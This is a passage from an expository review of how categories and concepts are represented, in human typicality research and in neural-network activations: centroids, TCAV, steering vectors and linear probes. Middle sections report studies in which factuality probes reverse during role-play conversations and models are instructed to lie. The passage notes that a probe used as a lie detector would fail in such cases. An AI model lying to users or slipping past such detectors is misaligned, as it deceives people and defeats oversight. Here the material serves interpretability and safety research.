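Rosch had reported near-perfect agreement because she compared the average ratings of groups. A standard formula from test theory shows how much difference this makes. If two people's ratings correlate at $r$ on average, and their individual quirks are independent, the average ratings of two groups of $n$ people correlate at

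$$R = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the averages of groups of 10 correlate at 0.91 and those of groups of 50 at 0.98. The average is therefore very stable even when it describes most individuals only moderately well. Scott replies that this is normal in psychology and harmless as long as the averages predict other things. Scott also notes that people disagreed with their own ratings mostly on items of middling typicality, where a rating scale leaves the most room to waver.

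Some of the disagreement seems to come from people imagining different contexts. Dieciuc and Folstein cite a 2006 study by Yeh and Barsalou in which the correlation between different people's ratings was 0.45 without a context and 0.70 with one. The correlation between one person's ratings two weeks apart rose less, from 0.81 to 0.88.

### Membership is harder to move

In *A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings* (Caplan and Barr, 1988), context affected ratings of typicality more than ratings of category membership. Caplan and Barr asked 31 adults to rate two members of each of ten categories in contrasting sentences. For boats, the members were a ferry and a raft, and the sentences described boys exploring a stream or cars that had to reach an island. On average, 77% of people reversed their ranking of the two members between sentences when they rated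 typicality, but only 37% did so when they rated how clearly each item belonged to the category.

Part of this gap may come from the rating scale. Someone who thinks ferries and rafts are equally clear examples of boats would give both the top membership rating in every sentence, and Caplan and Barr did not count ties as reversals. But membership reversals were more common in categories whose meaning depends on relations to other things ($r = 0.67$ across the ten categories). For instance, a piece of driftwood becomes a tool when someone uses it to scrape a picture in the sand. This suggests that membership in goal-derived categories may depend more on context than membership in categories like birds.

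A purpose alone may not be enough to change membership, however. In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) had 60 students decide whether items belonged to eight categories, with 24 items per category. A third of the students received no context, a third received a practical purpose, such as making a department store's stock easy to search, and a third received a technical purpose, such as drafting tax rules. The researchers expected a purpose to reduce disagreement about borderline cases such as rugs and telephones.

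Context had almost no effect on the students' answers. The share of answers that went against the majority was 18.6% without a context, 17.1% with a practical purpose and 18.0% with a technical one. After three to four weeks, students gave the same answer again 90%, 91% and 89% of the time, respectively. In every condition, typicality ratings that another group had made without context predicted the answers, with an average correlation of 0.95. When a new group had to explain the scenarios aloud first, disagreement under the technical purpose rose to 21%.

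The exception was the department store scenario, which made students less likely to count electrical appliances as furniture, presumably because stores sell them in another department. Hampton and colleagues concluded that a familiar situation can change categorisation where an abstract purpose does not. They had deliberately avoided purposes that favoured one part of a category. They expected, for example, that a foundation promoting public fitness would be more willing to count disco dancing as a sport and less willing to count chess. Their results are therefore good evidence against the idea that categories are vague mainly because nobody has stated a purpose, but weaker evidence that purposes never matter.

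### Whether all concepts are ad hoc

Dieciuc and Folstein try to reconcile these findings by distinguishing two kinds of typicality. Structural typicality reflects similarities stored in long-term memory through experience, so it changes slowly. Functional typicality reflects how well an item fits the current situation, and people work it out as needed. A robin is a structurally typical bird, while a chicken is functionally typical when the topic is a farm. They suggest that people rely more on functional typicality when the context is more specific.

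A 1999 experiment by Federmeier and Kutas provides evidence against the suggestion that specific contexts weaken stored similarities. People read that, to make a hotel look like a tropical resort, rows of something had been planted along its driveway. The expected word was "palms". An electrical response in the brain showed that "pines" was harder to process than "palms" but easier than "tulips". If the suggestion were right, the advantage that "pines" gets from being another tree should shrink as the sentence points more strongly to "palms". Instead, across such sentences, words like "pines" became easier to process as the context pointed more strongly to the expected word.

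Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) go further in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggesting that the stability of concepts may be an illusion and that people construct every concept anew from the current cues and context. They make the same claim in their 2015 chapter, *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*.

Barsalou argued in 1987 that people's representations of all categories vary with context, and still holds this view. But in an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Barsalou objects that calling every concept ad hoc merges two phenomena. The first is that people represent any category differently on different occasions. The second, which does not apply to birds, is that goal-derived categories group things regardless of which features normally occur together.

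If a category's structure changes only with context, a researcher can recompute the centroid in each context and may get a good summary every time. Recomputing it would not help with an ad hoc category such as things to save from a fire, whose members have little in common in any context.

Others question whether varying judgements show that the concept has changed. Scott argues that Roth and Shoben's participants may have been rating examples of a new concept, "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", while their concept of a beverage stayed the same. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, replies to Casasanto and Lupyan by distinguishing the concept people store from the concept as they use it on a given occasion. On this account, the stored concept can be stable even if each use is different.

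Typicality can change with context even when the representations of a category's members stay fixed. In *Modelling Categorisation Effects with LSA*, Connell (2000) simulated both typicality and the effects of context on it using latent semantic analysis, an early language model that derives a single fixed vector for each word from the words it occurs with. "Chicken" has the same vector in a farmyard context as in any other, so only what the researcher compares it with can change. A shift in typicality is therefore not evidence that the members' representations have changed. Finding out whether they have requires examining the representations themselves, which is easier in a neural network than in a person.

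### Pooling contexts and carrying a centroid between them

A researcher can mishandle context in two ways. Pooling means averaging examples from several contexts into one centroid. Carrying means computing a centroid or direction in one context and using it in another. The consequences depend on how the context changes the activations.

Suppose that moving from context A to context B shifts every activation by the same vector $s$. The difference of means within each context is then the same vector $v$. Carrying it from A to B keeps the ranking of examples intact, but every score changes by $v \cdot s$, so the old cutoff may fail, much as it did for Labov's cups. Pooling can do more damage. If a share $p$ of the members and a share $q$ of the non-members come from B, the pooled difference is

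$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = v + (p - q)\,s.$$

This does no harm if members and non-members have the same mix of contexts. But if 90% of the members and 10% of the non-members come from B, the result is $v + 0.8s$, which mostly detects the context when the shift is large.

The difference between class means can also change with context. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the differences in contexts A and B, each of length 1, with a cosine of $\rho$ between them. Pooling equal amounts of data from both contexts weakens the difference, as it does with any two subgroups, and cancels it if $v_A$ and $v_B$ are opposite. Using $v_A$ to score examples in context B separates the class means there by $v_A \cdot v_B = \rho$, so if $\rho$ is negative, members score lower on average than non-members.

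When a category's directions in two contexts are opposite, a detector built from the pooled examples fails to detect the category, and a detector carried from one context to the other gets the answers backwards. The pooled failure is easier to notice because the detector does badly on the examples used to build it. The carried detector may be perfect in its original context, so testing it there would not reveal the problem.

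### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a reversal of this kind. They studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using a probe (a classifier that predicts a property from activations) meant to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

To train the probe, the researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, and they checked the results by hand. Balancing the answers this way prevents the probe from succeeding by detecting the word "yes". Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective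 conscious experiences). The researchers gave the model each question with each answer and recorded its activations at the answer. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activations from 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

They summarised the results with a margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin over a set of questions $Q$ is

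$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

Because the probe is linear, with $\phi = w \cdot h + b$ for an activation $h$, the constant $b$ cancels and the margin equals

$$|Q|\; w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where the centroids come from the context under test. The margin thus compares the direction $w$, carried over from training, with the difference of means in the new context. A negative margin means that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They don't have to be opposite.

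The first test was a short conversation in which the user declared it "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. Two examples followed. Before the conversation, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation weakened after the instruction and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

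Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore refitted it on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation, so that the new probe had to score the factual answer highly in either case.

They then replayed two longer conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The refitted probe still separated the answers to generic questions about as well as before. For questions about the conversation's topic, however, the margin became negative in both cases. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were correct, where 50% is chance:

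| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A conversation with Gemma itself had similar effects, so the reversal did not depend on the conversations coming from another source. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Science-fiction stories changed the margins much less than the conversations did, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious.

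The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the last token before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed answers to the chakra questions towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still worked roughly as intended. Because this direction comes from a different position in the text, the experiment does not show that the factuality probe's direction affects the model's answers.

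### Did the concept move, or did the probe measure something else?

These results could mean that the model's representation of factuality changed during the conversation, or that the probe had all along measured something that usually accompanies factuality, such as what the character the model is playing would claim, rather than factuality itself.

At the end of the chakras conversation, the same direction still separated true from false answers to generic questions, such as those about sound in a vacuum. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on generic questions inside these conversations, which may exaggerate this stability, but other layers gave similar results. On the first reading, then, the conversation moved particular statements across the boundary without reversing the factuality direction as a whole.

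Several results favour the second reading. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the probe's classification reversed each time the speaker changed. It would be odd for a model's knowledge to change that often, but a character's claims change whenever the speaker does. When a final exchange had the model criticise its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved partway back towards the factual answers. Lampinen and colleagues also lean towards a role-play explanation.

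The refitted probe rules out only the simplest version of this reading. A direction that tracked whatever answer the model was about to give would have failed on the opposite-day examples. But someone playing opposite day doesn't sincerely claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. "What this character sincerely claims" would therefore match the facts in both sets of training examples and depart from them only in the role-plays. If that is what the probe measured, membership in its category really did change, and the probe followed it correctly. If the category is "true statements", the labels never changed and the probe was wrong. (The labels are debatable for some questions about consciousness, but less so for those about chakras.)

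Such a reversal can develop within a single pass through a model. In a later study, *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to be honest or to lie. At each layer, they subtracted the centroid of false statements from that of true ones, separately for each instruction. Once true and false statements had separated, the two resulting directions were roughly parallel, but they became perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the later layers. The pattern held across 156 ways of telling the model to lie. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to say whether something was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint.

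Yang, Chan and colleagues describe this as a rotation, but it does not require any single representation to rotate. They kept only the trials in which the model followed instructions, so in the lying condition a true statement always led to the answer "false". Suppose an activation contains a component $f$ for whether the statement is true and a perpendicular component $g$ for the answer the model is about to give, each with a plus or minus sign. Then

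$$v_{\text{honest}} = 2(f + g), \qquad v_{\text{lying}} = 2(f - g), \qquad \cos = \frac{\|f\|^2 - \|g\|^2}{\|f\|^2 + \|g\|^2}.$$

If the truth component dominates in early layers and the answer component in later ones, the cosine falls smoothly from 1 to −1, even though $f$ and $g$ never change direction.

Pooling is useful in this model because the average of the two directions is $2f$, which keeps the truth component and cancels the answer component. Refitting a probe on opposite-day examples works on the same principle. It removes what differs between the training contexts, but it can't remove anything that matches the truth in all of them.

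To find the parts of the model responsible, Yang, Chan and colleagues also replaced the activations of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the honest run with averages from the lying run. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answers, and the rotation grew along with it. Replacing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. The researchers take this to mean that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

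Their results fit the second reading of the opposite-day reversal, since the model seems to work out the truth first and the required answer later. They fit less well with the role-plays, where Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal from the point where factuality first became readable, about a third of the way through the model. Perhaps a model told to lie computes the truth and then inverts it, while a model in a role-play never computes the truth separately. But the two studies used different models and positions in the text, which may explain the contrast instead. Under any of these explanations, a probe used as a lie detector would give the wrong result in the chakras conversation.

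### Groups by prompt type, task and language

Context also affects activations in less dramatic ways. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the angles between concepts' activations to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would handle badly. They found that activations clustered by prompt type and task family, and that the angles mostly reflected which clusters the examples came from.

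For example, suppose each activation is the sum of a cluster mean of length 3 and a concept component of length 1, with all means and components perpendicular to one another. Activations for two unrelated concepts in the same cluster then have a cosine of $9/10 = 0.9$, while activations for the same concept in two different clusters have a cosine of only $1/10 = 0.1$. Someone comparing the raw activations would conclude that the unrelated concepts were nearly identical and that the single concept was two different ones.

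Lu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from each activation $h(x)$ the mean of its own cluster $\gamma(x)$:

$$h_c(x) = h(x) - \mu_{\gamma(x)}.$$

In the example above, this changes the cosines from 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct values of 0 and 1. In their experiments, it made the angles more comparable between clusters and improved the predictions. Gupta and colleagues had done something similar for the weekdays, centring each excerpt separately. Subtracting one overall mean, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions, would not remove the differences between clusters.

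Lu and colleagues represented each language by a set of directions instead of a mean. For Spanish, these were the directions along which activations varied most across Spanish texts. A language affects many aspects of a text, and a single vector could miss most of them.

Centring each group separately can also remove part of the concept. If a share $\pi$ of a group's examples are members, and members differ from non-members by $v$, then centring puts the average member at $(1-\pi)v$ and the average non-member at $-\pi v$. Take two equally large groups, one with 90% members and the other with 10%. Without centring, the pooled difference of means is $v + 0.8s$, where $s$ is the shift between the groups. After centring it is $0.36v$, which is shorter than $v$ but has the same direction. But if one group contains only members and the other only non-members, the difference after centring is zero.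 For example, if all of a researcher's harmful requests use one template and all the harmless ones use another, centring each template's requests would remove harmfulness along with the template. No calculation on those examples could separate the two, so the researcher would need harmful and harmless requests in both templates.

Centring would not have prevented the reversals over a conversation either, because subtracting a context's mean shifts the factual and non-factual answers by the same amount. The shift cancels out of the margin score and leaves its sign unchanged.

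## How the failure shows up in concept scores and steering

A researcher who uses one average vector for a category that needs several may wrongly conclude that the concept is rare, irrelevant or hard to steer. Which mistake they make depends on how they use the vector.

### Missed members and misleading examples

In the earlier case of two subgroups with perpendicular directions, sampled 90–10, the difference of means is (0.9, 0.1) if the directions have length 1 and the non-members average zero. Typical members of the larger subgroup score 0.9 on it, typical members of the smaller one score 0.1, and typical non-members score 0. A cutoff halfway between the two centroids is at 0.41, so the detector rejects nearly all of the smaller subgroup. If the clusters are tight, a lower cutoff would recover those members. In the earlier 80–20 sample, no cutoff would have accepted the zebras and rejected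 the unstriped animals, because the zebras scored lower.

The area under the ROC curve falls only slightly when a detector fails on a small share of a category's members. If it ranks 90% of members above every non-member and the other 10% no better than chance, the area is still 0.95.

In the same example, a researcher who describes the concept from its 20 highest-scoring examples will see only members of the larger subgroup, which will make the concept look more consistent than it is. If scores within each subgroup have a standard deviation of 0.2, a member of the smaller subgroup must score four standard deviations above its subgroup's average to match an average member of the larger one.

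The top examples may also share something that has nothing to do with the concept, since averaging keeps whatever the subgroups have in common. Take four equally common kinds of striped animal with perpendicular directions of length 1, all photographed on grass, and let grass add a component of length 0.8. If the plain animals were photographed elsewhere, the difference of means is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{4}(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4) + 0.8\,g.$$

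A striped animal on grass scores 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 on the "striped" vector. A plain animal on grass scores 0.64, while a striped animal on sand scores only 0.25, because the vector mostly represents grass.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, looked up which tokens were most aligned with a vector for date-related programming in the language model Qwen3-8B. For a plain difference of means, the top three were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After they filtered out variation shared with other concepts, the top three were fragments of code for handling dates and times. Such lists are only a rough guide to what a vector does when added to the model, but the first list would mislead anyone who used it to describe the concept.

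A concept that can be detected well may still cause problems in other uses, such as steering. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept even if there is no consistent direction along which a researcher could change it.

### A decisive concept with a score near 0.5

TCAV can make a concept that decides a prediction look irrelevant. Take the planar layout again, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Suppose the network has an output for "striped animal" that multiplies the two coordinates:

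$$h(a_1, a_2) = a_1 a_2, \qquad \nabla h = (a_2, a_1).$$

The output is +1 for every tiger and zebra and −1 for every lion and cow, so it depends entirely on the either-or concept. A researcher computes a CAV as a difference of means from the sample with 80% tigers, which gives (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to length 1. They then test it on 100 pictures from the class:

| Animal | Pictures | Output | Gradient | Sensitivity |
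|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 52 | +1 | (1, 1) | +1.41 |
| Zebra | 48 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −1.41 |

The TCAV score is 0.52. A different CAV would not help, because the sensitivity to any direction $(v_1, v_2)$ is $v_1 + v_2$ for tigers and $-(v_1 + v_2)$ for zebras. Unless that sum is zero, the score is always 0.52 or 0.48. With 50 pictures of each animal, it would always be exactly 0.5, and the concept would fail the significance test that Kim and colleagues proposed.

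Researchers interpret scores near 0.5 differently. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes such a score as implying "no consistent effect", which is literally true here. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) take it to mean that the concept has minimal influence, which would be wrong in this case.

A score near 0.5 can also come from a concept that has little influence. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that the sensitivities are then close to zero, so small errors in the CAV flip their signs. Collecting more examples makes the CAV more stable but can leave the score just as unstable. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote.

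Graded votes still cancel. Since $\Phi(\alpha S) + \Phi(-\alpha S) = 1$, a tiger and a zebra together still contribute one vote, and the score stays between 0.50 and 0.52 for every $\alpha$. The signed sensitivities also cancel when averaged, giving 0.06. Their absolute values average 1.41, whereas the average for a weak concept would be close to zero. Large sensitivities of both signs show that the direction has opposite effects on different examples. If the positive ones belong to tigers and the negative ones to zebras, the likely reason is a heterogeneous category.

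This example is artificial, but Nicolson and colleagues found a milder version in a trained network. They used synthetic images in which one class was "striped triangles on the left". A CAV built from the subgroup of striped examples with stripes on the left had a high score for this class, but the scores of a CAV built from the subgroup with stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. Scores can also conflict between layers, for a reason unrelated to subgroups. For the class "solid red squares", the CAV for "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although both layers encoded the shape well.

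Steering has the same problem, because a small push along $v$ changes the output by approximately the strength of the push times the sensitivity. Adding half the CAV to the activations above raises a tiger's "striped" output from 1 to 1.83 and lowers a zebra's from 1 to 0.42. With equal numbers of each, the average rises from 1 to 1.13. Reporting only the average would make this look like a modest success, although the output fell for half the inputs.

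### One steering vector for four visual tasks

In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) blame this kind of averaging for the poor results of steering in models that answer questions about images. They mainly studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B on CV-Bench, a benchmark whose four tasks are judging spatial relations, counting objects, comparing distances and comparing depths.

For each task they took 128 separate examples and ran each one through the model twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. They averaged the activations in layer 16 over the tokens of each answer and subtracted:

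$$\delta_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}.$$

The usual method averages all these differences into one vector and applies it to every question. MAST instead chooses a vector for each question. It uses a second activation $c_i$ from each example, recorded just before the answer begins. An algorithm called K-medoids sorts these activations into five clusters per task. It represents each cluster by its medoid, the actual member with the smallest total distance to the others. (Chen and colleagues use squared distances, which makes the medoid the member closest to the cluster's centroid.)

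When a new question arrives, MAST measures the cosine similarity $s_c$ between the question's activation and each of the 20 medoids. It selects the three most similar clusters and adds a weighted sum of their vectors to the model's activations:

$$v = \sum_c w_c\, v_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}/T}}, \qquad T = 0.5.$$

Each $v_c$ blends the medoid's difference $\delta$ with a smoothed version built from the cluster's mean and its eight main directions of variation. The weights are fairly even; for instance, similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

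The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| LLaVA-v1.5 | No steering | Random direction | Mean difference | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 59.62 | 59.42 | 56.15 | 79.04 |
| Count | 47.46 | 49.52 | 46.67 | 53.81 |
| Distance | 23.33 | 27.08 | 22.92 | 39.58 |
| Depth | 73.33 | 73.33 | 73.12 | 99.58 |
| Average | 50.94 | 52.34 | 49.72 | 68.00 |

The mean difference did worse than no steering, and worse than a random direction of matched length, even though Chen and colleagues had tuned its strength on separate validation questions. MAST improved performance on all four tasks. The gain was smaller on Qwen2-VL-7B, which started with much higher scores. Its average was 77.40% without steering, 77.39% with the mean difference and 80.84% with MAST, and the improvement in counting was not statistically significant.

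In other results from the study, steering helped some tasks and harmed others. Linear-AcT, a method that shifts activations with a fitted linear map, raised accuracy on Distance by 6 points but lowered it on the other three tasks by 6 to 12 points. On the validation questions, using MAST in layer 8 raised accuracy on Distance by 40 points over no steering but lowered it on Relation and Count. Chen and colleagues also used an extended version of MAST with weights chosen for each task. Applying the Distance weights to Depth questions cut accuracy on them to 12.08%, an extreme case because those weights amplify one direction at least a hundredfold.

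Even within a task, a method with a higher average score can do worse on some questions. MAST answered 122 Distance questions correctly that Linear-AcT got wrong, but the reverse was true of 72 others.

### Whether clusters explain the gain

Chen and colleagues argue that MAST works because each task's activations form several clusters with conflicting steering directions. The average cosine similarity between the five medoids' directions was 0.030 for Distance, 0.055 for Depth, 0.223 for Relation and 0.356 for Count. The average similarity between the clusters' directions and the mean direction ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, roughly as the earlier formula for averaging several directions predicts.

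These figures show that the examples differ, but not that they form clusters. Each medoid's direction comes from a single example, and two examples from the same cluster might be just as dissimilar. K-medoids also returns five clusters whenever a researcher asks for five, even if the data form one round cloud. The clusters scored between 1.8 and 2.1 on the Davies–Bouldin index, where a score of 2 means that the average spreads of two neighbouring clusters add up to twice the distance between their centres. Such clusters could still be separate in high dimensions, but the score is hardly evidence that they are.

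Chen and colleagues also show a two-dimensional UMAP map on which each task's mean falls in an empty region between clusters. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it does not preserve distances or densities faithfully, so a gap on the map may not exist in the original 4,096-dimensional space. The mean of a single high-dimensional cloud is also far from every member. In addition, the clusters consist of activations recorded before the answer, while the steering vector is an average of the differences $\delta_i$, so an empty region around the mean activation is little evidence of one around the steering vector.

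They also claim that the steering signal within each cluster has few dimensions, since 17 directions capture at least 90% of its variance. But with 128 examples in five clusters, a cluster has about 26 members on average. Twenty-six points can vary in at most 25 directions around their mean, so 17 is about two thirds of the maximum for a cluster of that size.

The experiments show that the choice of vector matters. MAST's average accuracy barely changed without the smoothing (67.67%), but with only one medoid per task it fell to 39.54%, below the accuracy without steering. This drop may have a simpler explanation than each task having several clusters. If there are only four medoids and MAST still combines the nearest three, at least two must come from the wrong task.

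Average accuracy on the validation questions was highest with 64 clusters per task (72.88%, compared with 67.72% for five). With 64, each cluster has only about two examples, so MAST resembles an exemplar model more than a model with a few prototypes. Chen and colleagues kept five clusters because accuracy on Distance fell from 43.33% to 20.83% with 64.

Under their explanation, Distance should have benefited most from using one cluster at a time, because its medoids had the most nearly perpendicular directions. But when MAST used only the nearest medoid, accuracy on Distance fell to 26.67%, the same as without steering, while accuracy on Relation and Count improved.

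The study compares MAST with a single mean vector for all four tasks and with one medoid per task. It doesn't compare MAST with one mean vector per task, which could show whether the clusters within tasks add anything. It is also unclear what the vectors contain, since they come from activations recorded while the model was reading answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced the two answers with instructions to use or ignore the image, steering lowered accuracy on the validation questions from 47.30% to 22.01%. They tried only one pair of instructions, but part of MAST's success may depend on features of the answers rather than on visual skill. The study is good evidence that a single vector served these four tasks badly, but weak evidence that each task has several natural clusters.

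### Distractors in classifier directions

A CAV can fail even when its category is compact. Pahde and colleagues distinguish the concept's signal from distractors, which are anything else that varies in the activations. A linear classifier uses distractors whenever they help separate the classes, so its direction can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation depends on stripes and lighting, while the second depends only on lighting. The difference of means is (1, 0). If the coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels the lighting in the first and makes stripes easier to detect. But suppose the gradient of the output is (0.5, 1) in every picture. Adding stripes raises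 the output at a rate of 0.5, while moving along the classifier's direction changes it at a rate of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The TCAV score would therefore be 0, even though adding stripes raises the output in every picture.

Pahde and colleagues tested this with images in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The resulting change in an image's activation gave them the concept's true direction. The difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's direction was in every convolutional layer of VGG16, on all three datasets, although the classifier separated the examples better. They also used images of artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, so the part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The difference of means gave the most extreme score possible in three networks, while the classifiers did so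 in only one.

The choice of direction also mattered when they trained networks to stop relying on the timestamp. With timestamps on every test image, this training raised VGG16's accuracy from 28% to 36% when they found the direction with a common type of classifier, and from 28% to 69% when they used the difference of means.

Adding or removing the concept in matched images can show whether the problem is distractors or a heterogeneous category. If it is distractors, the activations change in similar directions, but the classifier's direction is different. In the planar example, where the category is heterogeneous, they change in opposite directions. Painting stripes on a lion would move its activation by (0, 2), to where the tigers are, and painting them on a cow would move its activation by (0, −2), to where the zebras are. Switching to a difference of means would fix the distractor problem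 but not the heterogeneity.

### Nuisance topics

A difference of means also includes any unrelated feature that is more common among the concept's examples than among the others. Xenos and colleagues measured the harm by deliberately introducing such a feature. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

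The steering vector for each concept was its centroid minus the average of all the concepts' centroids. With the natural mix, steering with this vector scored 0.565 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. With the skewed mix, it scored 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the planted topic direction $u$ had by then reached 0.849, so the component of a unit-length push perpendicular to the topic was only about 0.53 long.

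Removing the topic from the vector $\delta$,

$$\delta' = \delta - u\,(u \cdot \delta),$$

brought the score to 0.583. This requires knowing the topic. Xenos and colleagues' own method does not. It looks for directions in which the target concept's activations are large while those of the other concepts are small on average, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies in those directions. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, and its similarity with the topic direction was 0.071.

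A nuisance topic and a neglected subgroup can look alike because both can come from a lopsided sample, but balancing the sample helps to tell them apart. Balancing removes the nuisance and improves steering if the concept has the same direction in every topic, but it shortens the average vector if the subgroups have opposing directions. With the striped animals, it reduces the vector to zero. The recovery to 0.583 suggests that a single vector suited these ten concepts reasonably well once the topic was removed.

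The entanglement that Nicolson and colleagues describe is a similar problem, but it can arise in the network's own training data. They trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour wasn't part of the class definition. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Testing red non-triangles and non-red triangles would separate the two concepts.

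### Signals in a few tokens

Detectors can also miss members because the concept appears in only a small part of each example. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits an image or text into tokens and computes an activation for each. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token by its dot product with a concept vector. On a dataset of labelled surfaces, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, even at the best layer. Yet most images containing the concept had at least one token above that threshold.

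Goldberg and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Suppose an attention head both reads and writes the concept's direction. A token's score $s_i$ then changes to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j,$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ grows with $s_i s_j$. Tokens with high scores pay most attention to other tokens with high scores, so they gain the most. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this widens the gap between any two tokens with different scores. When a few tokens score far above the rest, the gaps at the top widen fastest.

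Averaging over tokens mixes these few strong signals with many weak ones. Goldberg and colleagues compared it with using only the highest-scoring token in each example. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of members found with the share of detections that are correct, for the model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct:

| Dataset | Average over tokens | Highest token |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
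| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection was best when the cutoff included only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens, but directions from sparse autoencoders gave similar results across a range of cutoffs.

This is evidence about missed tokens and only weak evidence about missed subgroups, but a researcher could easily confuse the two. If small or partly hidden zebras produce only a few strong tokens, averaging over tokens could make a detector miss them even though they share a direction with the tigers. A researcher can check this by scoring each example by its highest-scoring token and seeing which members the detector still misses. If the zebras now score as high as the tigers, averaging was the problem. The vector does not represent the zebras if even their highest-scoring tokens score no better than those of unstriped animals.

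## Checks on the geometry of the activations

Many of these failures show up in the averaged activations, so a researcher can check for them before using the vector, without running the network again. A sensible first check is whether the examples' activations point in similar directions, which takes a few lines of code. The researcher can then look for gaps along single lines, look for clusters in several dimensions, and finally compare distances.

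The checks should use the same quantities that the researcher averaged. These are the members' activations for a centroid that describes a category, and the differences within each pair, $\delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$, for a steering vector built from pairs. If the examples have no natural partners, as with photographs of striped animals, $\delta_i$ can be a member's activation minus the centroid of the non-members.

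### Directional agreement

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varies widely between inputs and depends more on the dataset than on the model. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations used to build each vector. Joschka Braun extended this work in a master's thesis of June 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, put online in February 2026.

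Both used the model Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as the behaviour. For 250 questions per behaviour, the researchers ran the model once with each answer filled in, recorded the activations in layer 13, and averaged the differences into a steering vector $v$. They then added $v$ while the model answered 500 other questions and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the intended answer. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector:

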